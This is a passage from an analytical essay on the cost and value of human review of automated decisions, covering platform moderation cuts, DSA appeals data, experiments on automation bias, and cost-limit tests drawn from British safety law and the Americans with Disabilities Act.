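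When Facebook lost reviewers, removals fell in some of the areas that depended on them most. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020), the company acted on 1.7 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. On Instagram, which Facebook also owns, the number fell from 1.3 million to 275,000. Facebook's figure had already dropped from 5 million in late 2019, so the pandemic doesn't explain the whole decline. Over the same two quarters, the number of hate speech posts the company acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, credited better software in English, Spanish, Arabic and other languages.

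Facebook also stopped offering many appeals. EFF, an American digital rights group, compared Instagram's removals for terrorist content in the two quarters. Users appealed about 8,100 removals in the first quarter and none in the second. Instagram restored 690 of the removed posts in the first quarter but only 70 in the second, although it removed almost as many posts as in the first.

On Facebook itself, however, the company restored 533,000 posts in the second quarter that it had removed as terrorist content, all without an appeal. In the first quarter it had restored about 199,000. Rosen said staff had looked for patterns in users' complaints instead of answering each one. One bad setting can cause thousands of similar mistakes, and correcting them together may help more people than reading appeals one by one. But this works only for mistakes that the company notices, and a person with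 an unusual case has no way to make the company review it.

Human review returned, at least in part. YouTube was bringing more moderators back by September 2020. The share of removed videos that it reinstated had risen from 0.4 per cent in late 2019 to 1.4 per cent in the spring of 2020, and it fell to 0.5 per cent in the later quarter. This is good evidence that a sudden cut in review need not be permanent. Facebook also brought many reviewers back, but it had used the emergency to speed up a planned reorganisation in which software would make more of the first decisions.

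Hate speech accounted for 7 or 8 of every 10,000 views on Facebook in the last quarter of 2020, down from 10 or 11 in the previous quarter, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (Rosen, 2021). This figure measures how often people saw hate speech, so it does not show whether Facebook was wrongly removing fewer harmless posts.

### What the EU requires after a complaint

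The EU's Digital Services Act does not require a person to approve a removal in advance, but Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. Platforms must also give the user a reasoned decision and promptly reverse mistakes.

This rule does not require a human to read every complaint. Software can draft the answer, and a platform might argue that an employee who oversees thousands of automated answers is supervising them. The word "solely" leaves room for a nominal reviewer, as it does in Article 22 of the GDPR.

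Cost affects which platforms the duty covers. Article 19, which EdLaw's *Online-platform gate and protection of minors* reproduces, exempts micro and small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million. They must still report their user numbers if a regulator asks. A firm that outgrows the exemption has twelve months to comply, and the largest platforms are never exempt, however few people they employ. A large platform therefore cannot refuse a complaint by arguing that review costs too much, although a Colorado lender could.

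Platforms must explain each restriction to the user in a statement of reasons, and online platforms above the size limit send a copy to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days in 2026, with 43 per cent of the decisions fully automated. This percentage is a poor measure of automation on social media because Google Shopping files the large majority of statements, almost all of them about product listings, according to Maynard's analysis of the database. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a 2025 study of 439 million statements from eight very large platforms, found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of their decisions automatically.

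Very large platforms also publish reports twice a year on the size, qualifications and languages of their moderation teams. On 2 December 2026, officials and platforms discussed inconsistencies between these reports and the database, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

### Who wins on appeal

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in two years, and that the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. At one minute per appeal and thirty hours of reading a week, about 900 people could have reviewed them all in that time. Human review on request therefore looks affordable for companies of this size, even in content moderation. But the reversal rate does not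 show that people read the appeals carefully.

Outside settlement bodies provide a more independent check, though on far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they overturned platforms' decisions in 52 per cent of the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One of them, based in Dublin, publishes more detail. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026:

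| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Platform did not send the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the disputes in which it could see the content. Most of these disputes were about posts the platform had left up. The Centre disagreed in 52 per cent of those about removed posts. As with insurance appeals, neither figure is an error rate for all decisions.

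The default decisions are more troubling. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms sent the relevant content in fewer than 150. Sometimes they said they could not find it, and sometimes they argued that the Act did not cover the dispute. A platform that does not answer loses by default, as does a lender that ignores a credit dispute in the United States. But the Centre's decisions are not binding, so a user who wins may not get the account back.

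The Centre's first report covered the period from November 2024. About two-thirds of the decisions the Centre overturned in that period were already defaults, according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster. In the later report, the share was about four-fifths. Much of the increase probably came from cases about account suspensions, which the Centre began to accept in June 2025.

### Fewer moderators, more users

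According to TikTok's reports, its EU moderation staff shrank between 2024 and 2026 while its user base grew. It had 6,354 moderation staff in the first half of 2024, slightly more than in late 2023 (Euronews, 2024). That number fell to 5,807 by December 2024 (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*) and to 3,738 in the first half of 2026 (Hutchinson). The number of EU users per moderator rose from about 27,000 at the end of 2024 to about 51,000 by mid-2026.

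Coverage in smaller languages was already thin before the cuts. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and eight for Croatian, who also handled Serbian posts. It had none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Six people each working forty hours a week can provide an average of 1.4 people on duty around the clock, not counting holidays and illness, so an Estonian user who appealed at night could not count on a quick answer from someone who read the language.

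TikTok reported 99.1 per cent accuracy for automated moderation in the second half of 2024. A year later it said that checks had confirmed 97.6 per cent of automated decisions as correct, according to Social Media Today. TikTok may have changed its method, but if the two figures measure the same thing, the error rate rose from 0.9 to 2.4 per cent while the number of moderators fell, which is one of the signs of erosion. If TikTok counts a removal as correct whenever nobody successfully appeals, it repeats Justice Powell's mistake in *Eldridge*.

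A small error rate also means many errors at this volume. TikTok removed about 104 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2026. If 2.4 per cent of the automated removals were wrong, TikTok made about 2.3 million mistakes. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals, though a standard reporting format that took effect in July 2025 may have changed what TikTok counts.

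On 1 July 2026 TikTok announced plans to eliminate 667 jobs in Ireland, 40 per cent of its staff there, mainly in trust and safety. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes earlier cuts of about 300 jobs in London, 300 in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany. TikTok said the London cuts were part of a reorganisation to concentrate safety work in fewer places and use advances in technology. Moderators in Berlin went on strike in July 2025 over the plan to replace them.

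The Irish technology workers' union, Data-CWU, objected that the jobs at risk include specialists in local languages, child abuse, self-harm and violent extremism. In 2020, Facebook had the most trouble doing without human reviewers in some of these areas. Today's software can handle many cases that the 2020 software could not, so that experience is only a warning of what could happen now. Israel reports that TikTok and Meta are moving some moderation to workers in lower-cost countries, so a drop in European jobs may overstate the loss of human review.

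Meta has also changed its threshold, but in the opposite direction. In January 2025 it said that its systems were removing too many harmless posts and that it would require more confidence before automatic removal, starting in the United States. It would use automatic detection mainly for illegal content and serious violations, and wait for a user's report for lesser ones. In the invented example, this resembles keeping the threshold at 95 and leaving many of the remaining posts alone. It saves human work and reduces wrongful removals, but more harmful posts stay up. About three months later, the contractor Telus began laying off about 2,000 moderators in Barcelona after Meta ended its contract there. Meta said the work was moving to other sites.

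European regulators have mostly targeted how platforms treat users rather than how many moderators they employ. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals system breaches the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. It objected that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their side or attach evidence in their appeals. A reviewer who sees only the post and the rule has little more information than the software had, much like MBNA's staff when they checked a disputed debt against their own screen. In July 2026, a few weeks before the first Irish redundancies were due, the Commission also accused TikTok of doing too little to protect minors. The Act does not set a minimum number of moderators, so cutting them is not in itself a breach.

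### What platforms could not do, and what they could

The platforms' best argument is that people cannot check everything before it appears. For years, users have uploaded more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or more than 720,000 hours a day. If each moderator watched six hours a day, YouTube would need more than 120,000 of them working every day to watch each video once. Users would also have to wait for approval, and a law requiring review before posting would probably stop most people from posting at all.

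Checking only the posts that software removes is a much smaller task. Reviewing TikTok's automated removals in the EU in the first half of 2026 at one minute each would have taken about 1.6 million hours, the work of about 2,100 moderators at thirty hours a week. That is fewer than the 2,600 moderators TikTok shed between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. Calling this kind of review "impossible" is therefore too strong, although there are good reasons not to do it. Those moderators had other work, including reviewing posts that users reported and the software had missed. If TikTok's accuracy figure is right, a reviewer would have to check about 42 removals to find one mistake.

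Review can also harm moderators, who spend their days looking at violence and abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Using software to remove copies of a known abuse video spares people from seeing it again. EFF, which opposes heavy reliance on automation, accepts that human moderation "doesn't scale and comes with high social costs". It still considers people indispensable because software misreads context, for example by removing evidence of war crimes as terrorist propaganda. These points support using people for uncertain cases and appeals more than having them confirm every removal.

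Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives platforms more room to decide how much of this human work to do. It requires "proportionate systems and processes" for dealing with illegal content, and what is proportionate depends partly on the provider's size, its capacity and the risks it has found. Platforms must offer a complaints procedure that is easy to use and leads to appropriate action, but the Act does not say that a person must decide the complaint. Ofcom, the regulator, recommends in its codes of practice that large services give their moderation teams enough staff and training, but a platform may use other measures if it can show that they meet its duties. Data protection law may separately entitle people to human intervention when an automated decision significantly affects them, for example by closing an account they earn a living from.

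TikTok cut moderators' jobs in both Britain and the EU, although only the EU requires human supervision of complaints whatever the cost. This suggests that the wording of the law doesn't control staffing. The comparison is rough, because moderators in one country often review posts from others and the EU rule covers how complaints are handled rather than moderators' jobs. But it fits the pattern in recruitment and credit.

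## Does human review correct enough errors to be worth its cost?

How much people lose when a platform or an insurer cuts human review depends on how good the reviewers were. If reviewers rarely improve decisions, a duty to review everything makes organisations spend money for very little benefit, and a cost limit is a sensible response.

Reviewers can also make decisions worse. The cost test p × d × h ≥ c counts the wrong decisions a reviewer corrects but ignores the right ones she overturns. Let s be the share of right decisions that she spoils, and k the harm from spoiling one. A review is then worth its cost when

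p × d × h − (1 − p) × s × k ≥ c

In the invented example, a review was worth $50 and cost $30 when the lender's software had wrongly refused 20 per cent of the applicants who asked for one. Suppose the reviewers also approve 5 per cent of the applicants whom the software was right to refuse, and each of these bad loans does $500 of damage. These mistakes reduce the value of a review by 0.80 × 0.05 × $500 = $20, to $30, which only just covers its cost. If better software lowers the error rate to 8 per cent, the corrections are worth $20 per review but the new mistakes cost $23, so the lender should stop reviewing even if the reviewers are unpaid.

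This is a better argument for a cost limit than expense alone, and it grows stronger as software improves. How far it applies depends on d and s.

### Green's two objections

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

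Green's first objection is that most of the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require. They follow bad advice and override good advice. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often made the opposite mistake, overriding recommendations to release defendants and detaining them instead, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Agencies also buy software because it predicts better than their staff, which Green argues makes it difficult for the same staff to catch its mistakes.

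The second objection is that a nominal supervisor makes a bad system look acceptable. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing.

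Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that its staff can supervise it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Well-tested software could make most decisions that need little discretion, while people would continue to make those that depend on individual circumstances.

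Green's argument only partly supports a cost limit. Green would rely on testing before adoption rather than faith in reviewers, whereas a cost clause lets an organisation stop reviewing without testing anything. Colorado's legislature added its cost limit in the same act that dropped annual impact assessments, and both changes moved the law away from Green's proposal.

The evidence is also weaker for review on request, because most of it concerns people who decide with the software's advice in front of them. Green extends the conclusion to appeals, but someone who appeals often supplies facts that were missing from the software's data. When Michigan re-examined the fraud findings its software had made alone, it reversed 85 per cent of them.

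### What reviewers do in experiments

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on hiring and lending, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

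A third of the participants decided alone. The rest saw an AI system's grades for each applicant before choosing. One version of the system ignored gender and nationality, while the second used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on the second version could lead them to discriminate.

Participants gave little weight to either version of the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice, and those who received it earned no more than those who decided alone.

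Yet the AI's small remaining influence still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The discriminatory system led participants to discriminate against women and Italians, and they followed it as readily as the fair one. The Commission's accounts emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI, and EU Policy Lab (2025) that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair. Both descriptions are accurate, and together they give little reason to expect a reviewer to filter out prejudice.

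That experiment did not report separate rates for how often reviewers caught errors and how often they changed correct answers to wrong ones. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured both. The researchers showed 2,784 people in the United States tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. They had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in four of the seven that they scored.

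| Figure shown to participants | Share who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: misspelt, for example two digits confused | 82% |
| Wrong: copied from another year or category | about 77% |
| Wrong: broke the rules given for the task | 31% |
| Right, but hard to confirm without specialist knowledge | 21% |

Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. Someone who accepted every figure would have been right 43 per cent of the time, so checking was worthwhile. But this imaginary AI was wrong more often than right. If software is right 95 per cent of the time, reviewers who misjudge a third of its outputs would introduce far more errors than they corrected.

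Beck and colleagues found little sign that reviewers become less suspicious of a better system. Half the participants saw three wrong figures at the start and half saw three right ones, but the two groups treated the later figures almost identically. Attitudes to AI mattered more, since sceptics caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference.

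Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and this extra work led them to make fewer corrections. They let more errors through but also changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. An employer that demands written reasons only when a reviewer overrides the software should therefore expect fewer overrides, both correct and mistaken. Colorado's August draft avoids this by requiring a written justification for every completed review.

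In both of these experiments, people saw the AI's answer before giving their own. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), participants answered first. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave participants advice, attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The advice was wrong about half the time.

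In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9 per cent of the time and cadets did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. The researchers count this as good calibration, but in the experiment advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others. A vendor's assurances might sway a careful reviewer in the same way.

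Other results are just as mixed. Three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, the third with 1,345 civil servants, found no automation bias. In the second, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants in the third showed no such pattern, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had just made them alert to it. By contrast, *BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring experiment in which people chose equally between groups without AI but copied a racially biased AI's preferences up to 90 per cent of the time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence, the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

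A meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and others, which Wilson and colleagues cite, comes closest to an overall answer. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. Adding people lowered performance when the AI was better than they were, but otherwise the combination did better than either alone. This fits the lender's calculation, in which the same reviewers improve results with weak software and worsen them with good software. However, the average covers many kinds of joint work, and an appeal with new evidence is not a typical one.

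### Why reversal rates mislead

Few organisations run experiments on their own reviewers. They usually have a reversal rate, which counts reversals that correct errors together with reversals that introduce them. If two lenders each review 1,000 refusals and reverse 100, both have a reversal rate of 10%, even if most of the reversals were right at one lender and wrong at the other.

| | First lender | Second lender |
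|---|---|---|
| Refusals that were wrong | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 100 | 10 |
| Right refusals overturned | 0 | 90 |
| Reversal rate | 10% | 10% |

The second lender's reviewers introduce nine times as many errors as they correct, but the reversal rate doesn't show this. A low reversal rate is equally ambiguous. The EDPS cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. Officers could have agreed that often because they checked carefully and the system was accurate, or because they hardly checked at all.

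In their guidance, some regulators treat very frequent agreement between reviewers and the software as a sign that a decision is really automated. Green objects that software that needs frequent overrides should be improved or withdrawn. A target for overrides would also reward the second lender.

Planting known errors gives a much better measure. At airports, software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. A lender could add invented applications to the review queue, some wrongly refused and some rightly refused, to measure d and s directly. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others. By Beck and colleagues' figures, the same reviewers would score 82 per cent if an auditor planted only digit errors, but 31 per cent if the auditor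 planted only breaches of the rules.

Blind second reviews measure the software's influence on reviewers. A second person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. If first reviewers agree with the software much more often than blind reviewers do, the first reviewers are probably relying on it. The method misses errors that both people make, and two competent reviewers may disagree on hard cases.

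Later events can settle some of these disagreements. A lender can see whether people approved after a review repay their loans, which shows how many correct refusals its reviewers overturned. To learn whether its remaining refusals were correct, it would have to lend to a random sample of those applicants and accept the losses. A benefits agency may never learn whether someone meant to commit fraud, so it has to rely on planted cases and blind reviews.

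These checks need only a sample of files, so they cost much less than reviewing every file. They can show whether review works, but they are a poor substitute for an appeal. The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds harm after it has happened and does nothing for people outside the sample.

### Is the poor record a result of cost-cutting?

Defenders of human review can fairly reply to Green that organisations rarely give reviewers what they need. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline grades. These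 were design workshops and did not test accuracy. Cigna's doctors had far less time than the participants, at 1.2 seconds per claim.

Faas and colleagues draw on earlier work that sets four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to use it, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. Cost-cutting can damage all four. A tired reviewer with a quota and no access to the file meets none of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases the system is known to have got wrong, and making sure that overrides don't harm their careers where managers measure throughput.

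Still, better conditions would not fix everything. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were free to disagree with the AI and were paid by results, but they still did not correct its bias. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, though slower participants were somewhat more accurate after the researchers controlled for other differences. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify.

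Some improvements to human review cost little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, although *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that users rate such designs less favourably. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that they help when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

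That condition explains much about which errors reviewers catch. Participants caught a wrong digit because the right number was in the table they had, but missed errors that required them to apply a rule. A reviewer who gets only the software's inputs and score has to predict better than the software, and she will probably fail however long she takes. A reviewer with a bank statement showing that the applicant repaid her debt only has to read it. Cost-cutting therefore contributes to the poor record, but withholding evidence from reviewers does more damage than limiting their time.

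### What accuracy leaves out

People may also deserve a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. Someone who is refused a loan or a benefit may want to explain her case to a person who can understand it, and to know who is responsible for the answer. Green is sceptical of reviewers but accepts that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context. Green also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

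Legal scholars disagree about what rights individuals should have when machines make decisions about them. In a 2020 article, Aziz Huq considered several grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy and a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons. Huq concluded that none of them justifies a general right, and that an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision would usually serve people better. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in 2021 that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to testing and regulation of whole systems.

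The main disagreement is whether a system's good average performance is an adequate answer to one person. Huq has the stronger argument where a decision applies a definite rule to undisputed facts, because a hearing could not change the result. If the person disputes the facts or says that the rule does not fit her circumstances, Kaminski and Urban's argument is stronger. A system can be well calibrated across 100,000 applicants and still have the wrong record for one of them, and often only that applicant knows about the error.

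If a hearing has value in itself, a cost test should count that value as a benefit, and some reviews would be worth doing even though they seldom change the result. But an employee who approves a refusal in two seconds has not given the person a hearing, so the argument from dignity supports doing fewer reviews carefully rather than many as a formality.

Having someone to hold responsible is a weaker reason to insist on a reviewer. The managers who chose the software and set the quotas usually had more control over its errors than the clerk who missed one. Naming a reviewer can hide the managers' role, as it did in Detroit.

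### When a review earns its cost

Human review is most likely to be worth its cost when the reviewer has relevant evidence that the software lacked and can check that evidence more easily than she could redo the whole decision. The case for review is also stronger if the software is often wrong about the people who ask for one, if the reviewer is competent and free to disagree, and if a mistake would do serious harm that she can still prevent.

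The evidence reviewers have can matter more than the software's error rate. At an error rate of 8 per cent, the invented lender's reviewers did more harm than good. Suppose the lender reviews only applicants who bring documents that bear directly on the refusal, and the software is wrong about 8 per cent of them too. With the documents, reviewers correct 90 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturn only 1 per cent of the correct refusals. The average review now gains $36 from corrected errors and loses $4.60 from overturned correct refusals, so it is worth $31.40, slightly more than the $30 it costs.

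Difficulty alone is a poor guide to which cases people should handle. HIIG, a German research institute, calls human judgment indispensable for ambiguous loan applications. But in the field experiment on car lending, underwriters worked from mostly the same file as the software and did worst relative to it on risky and complex loans.

A cost limit could pick out the right cases if it compared the cost of a review with what the review would probably achieve. Colorado's August draft partly does this, because its factors include the magnitude of the harm and the value of reviewing the available primary evidence. Other factors, such as the company's size, affect what the company can afford but have little bearing on whether a reviewer would find a mistake. A deployer that knows exactly what a review costs still has to guess at the benefit if it has never measured p, d and s.

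The most expensive reviews, in which someone reads the applicant's documents and calls a former lender, are also the most likely to find an error. A company that cut reviews based on expense alone would lose these first and keep the ones in which someone only glances at the data the software used.

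## Which legal designs keep a cost limit from growing?

Legislators put cost limits on other duties long before they wrote rules on human review. British safety law excuses employers from precautions that cost too much, and American disability law does the same for adjustments to a job. Decades of cases under both laws show when cost excuses an employer. For its government software, Canada instead fixed the level of human involvement in advance, with no exception for expense.

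### Gross disproportion in British workplaces

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (a tunnel miners use to reach the coal). According to CASCAIDr's case summary *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable".

*Edwards* (1949) concerned a miner killed by a fall in one of these tunnels. The Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Bampton (2025), in a presentation on the test, adds that the owner must weigh them before the accident, and must subtract any savings the precaution brings from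 its cost.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies the same test to the modern duty to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of the regulator's approach for pipeline operators, gives it as a formula. An employer may leave out a precaution when

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

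HSE has no fixed factor, but its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they use 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high.

In the invented lender example, better software cut the value of a review to $20, but a review still cost $30. The cost is 1.5 times the benefit, so with a factor of 3 the lender must still provide the review. The table shows when the duty would end if each wrong refusal costs the applicant $500 and a reviewer corrects half of them.

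| Disproportion factor | Duty ends when a review is worth less than | Software's error rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain cost test) | $30 | 12% |
| 2 | $15 | 6% |
| 3 | $10 | 4% |
| 10 | $3 | 1.2% |

The factor also protects against bad estimates. Suppose reviewers have started rubber-stamping decisions, and a manager who trusts the low reversal rate values a review at $10 when a proper review would be worth $50. A plain cost test would let the lender end review. With a factor of 3, the lender must keep it, though only just, and still has a chance to discover the mistake.

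This protection is expensive. At an error rate of 8 per cent, the lender would spend $600,000 on 20,000 reviews that save applicants $400,000, and would probably pass some of the difference on to borrowers. Part of that spending buys a chance of finding a fault that affects later applicants, a benefit the formula omits. But multiplying the benefit cannot justify a review that does more harm than good. If reviewers' corrections are worth $20 and the good decisions they spoil cost $23, there is no net benefit to multiply by 3 or 10. Safety law seldom has this problem, because safety measures such as pit props rarely increase the danger they are meant to reduce.

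The factor also multiplies only the benefits the lender has to count. If the lender counts its own $50 gain from a correction but ignores the applicant's loss, a review is worth $2 at the lower error rate. Even a factor of 10 would not make the lender provide the review.

Other HSE rules address erosion more directly. An employer cannot use a cost calculation to undermine existing standards and good practice. If most lenders review refusals, a similar rule would stop any one lender from dropping review because its own figures looked unfavourable. HSE accepts that good practice can go out of date, so an employer can drop an old precaution if it shows that the practice no longer fits.

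HSE also assumes that people value health and safety more as they get richer, and raises the value of the benefits by about 2 per cent a year. This matters for human review because reviewers' wages tend to rise too. Suppose a review costs $30 and is worth $40. If the cost rises 2 per cent a year and nobody updates the estimate of harm, the review fails a plain cost test in the fifteenth year, even though the software has not improved.

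The British test has weaknesses. HSE concedes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on when a disproportion is gross. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that *Edwards* was a civil injury claim and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which makes it a less certain guide to criminal cases. The burden of proof is firmer, because section 40 of the 1974 act makes an accused employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Deaths at work in Great Britain have fallen by roughly four-fifths since 1974, but mining and heavy industry have also shrunk, so the fall does not show how much the legal test contributed.

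### Undue hardship in American disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for workers with disabilities unless doing so would cause "undue hardship", which Congress defined as "significant difficulty or expense". Judges must consider the resources of the whole company as well as those of the workplace concerned. An early draft would have excused an employer only if the accommodation threatened the survival of the business, according to Porter's *A New Look at the ADA's Undue Hardship Defense*. Congress softened this standard in a compromise.

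Unlike British law, which weighs cost against benefit, the hardship test compares cost with what the organisation can afford. A large lender could never show that a $30 review was an undue hardship, however accurate its software became. The limit therefore would not grow as the software improved, but it also would not direct reviewers to the cases where they do the most good.

The test's strength did not come from its wording alone. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also uses "undue hardship" to limit employers' duty to accommodate workers' religious practices, but Congress did not define the term there. In *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* (1977), the Supreme Court wrote that bearing more than a "de minimis" cost was an undue hardship, and this became the standard (Whiteford, Taylor & Preston, *Supreme Court Toughens Standard in Religious Accommodation Cases*, 2023). Research cited in *A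 Hobson's Choice Model for Religious Accommodation* found that employers consistently won religious cases unless they refused to consider any accommodation.

For about three decades, the phrase "undue hardship" imposed a serious duty on employers under disability law but very little under the law on religious accommodation. *SCOTUS will review religious accommodation standard*, by Constangy, a law firm for employers, called the religious test "pretty easy for employers to satisfy" and the disability test "almost impossible, at least if you're a large employer". The Supreme Court brought the two tests closer together in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). An employer refusing a religious accommodation must now show "substantial increased costs" in relation to its business, according to the Ninth Circuit's *10.19 Civil Rights—Title VII—Defense—Undue Hardship in Religious Accommodation Cases*. Colorado's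 legislature took the riskier course by leaving "commercially reasonable" undefined, although the attorney general's rules may define it.

The disability test also puts the burden of proof on the employer. Werner Enterprises, a trucking company, refused to hire a deaf driver, Victor Robinson, for a programme in which new drivers deliver goods with an instructor beside them. Werner argued that communicating without speech would fundamentally alter the training. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in July 2025 because Werner had "produced virtually no evidence", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Eighth Circuit Clarifies Limits of Undue Hardship Defense in ADA Case*. The company had not shown significant expense or any effect on its business as a whole.

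Enforcing the rule against Werner took almost seven years (Insurance Journal, 2025). A jury had awarded Robinson about a hundred times the final $372,000, but the law caps such damages at $300,000, according to FreightWaves' *Werner loses again on issue of deaf driver*. A company that expected to pay so little after so many years might still have found it cheaper to refuse.

Porter found that relatively few disability cases are decided on the cost of an accommodation. Workers have still lost most cases, usually over other parts of the act. Hoffman (2008) found that employers had won well over 90 per cent of cases since the act began. For many years, until Congress broadened the definition of disability in 2008, judges dismissed most claims because they did not consider the worker disabled. Judges can also rule against a worker without considering hardship if they accept the employer's account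 of which duties are essential to the job, or hold that the request was not "reasonable".

*Lessons Learned?* (Shu, 2026) covers every federal ruling Shu could find from 2023 and 2024 on requests to work from home because of a disability, 151 in total. Workers won 39.1 per cent of them, meaning only that the case could continue. They had won 49.2 per cent between April 2020 and the end of 2022, and their success rate fell even though the pandemic had just shown that people could do many of these jobs from home. Employers won 17 of the 18 appeals. In one appeal, a maintenance supervisor said he had done his job remotely for 14 months, and the judges replied that circumstances "might have changed".

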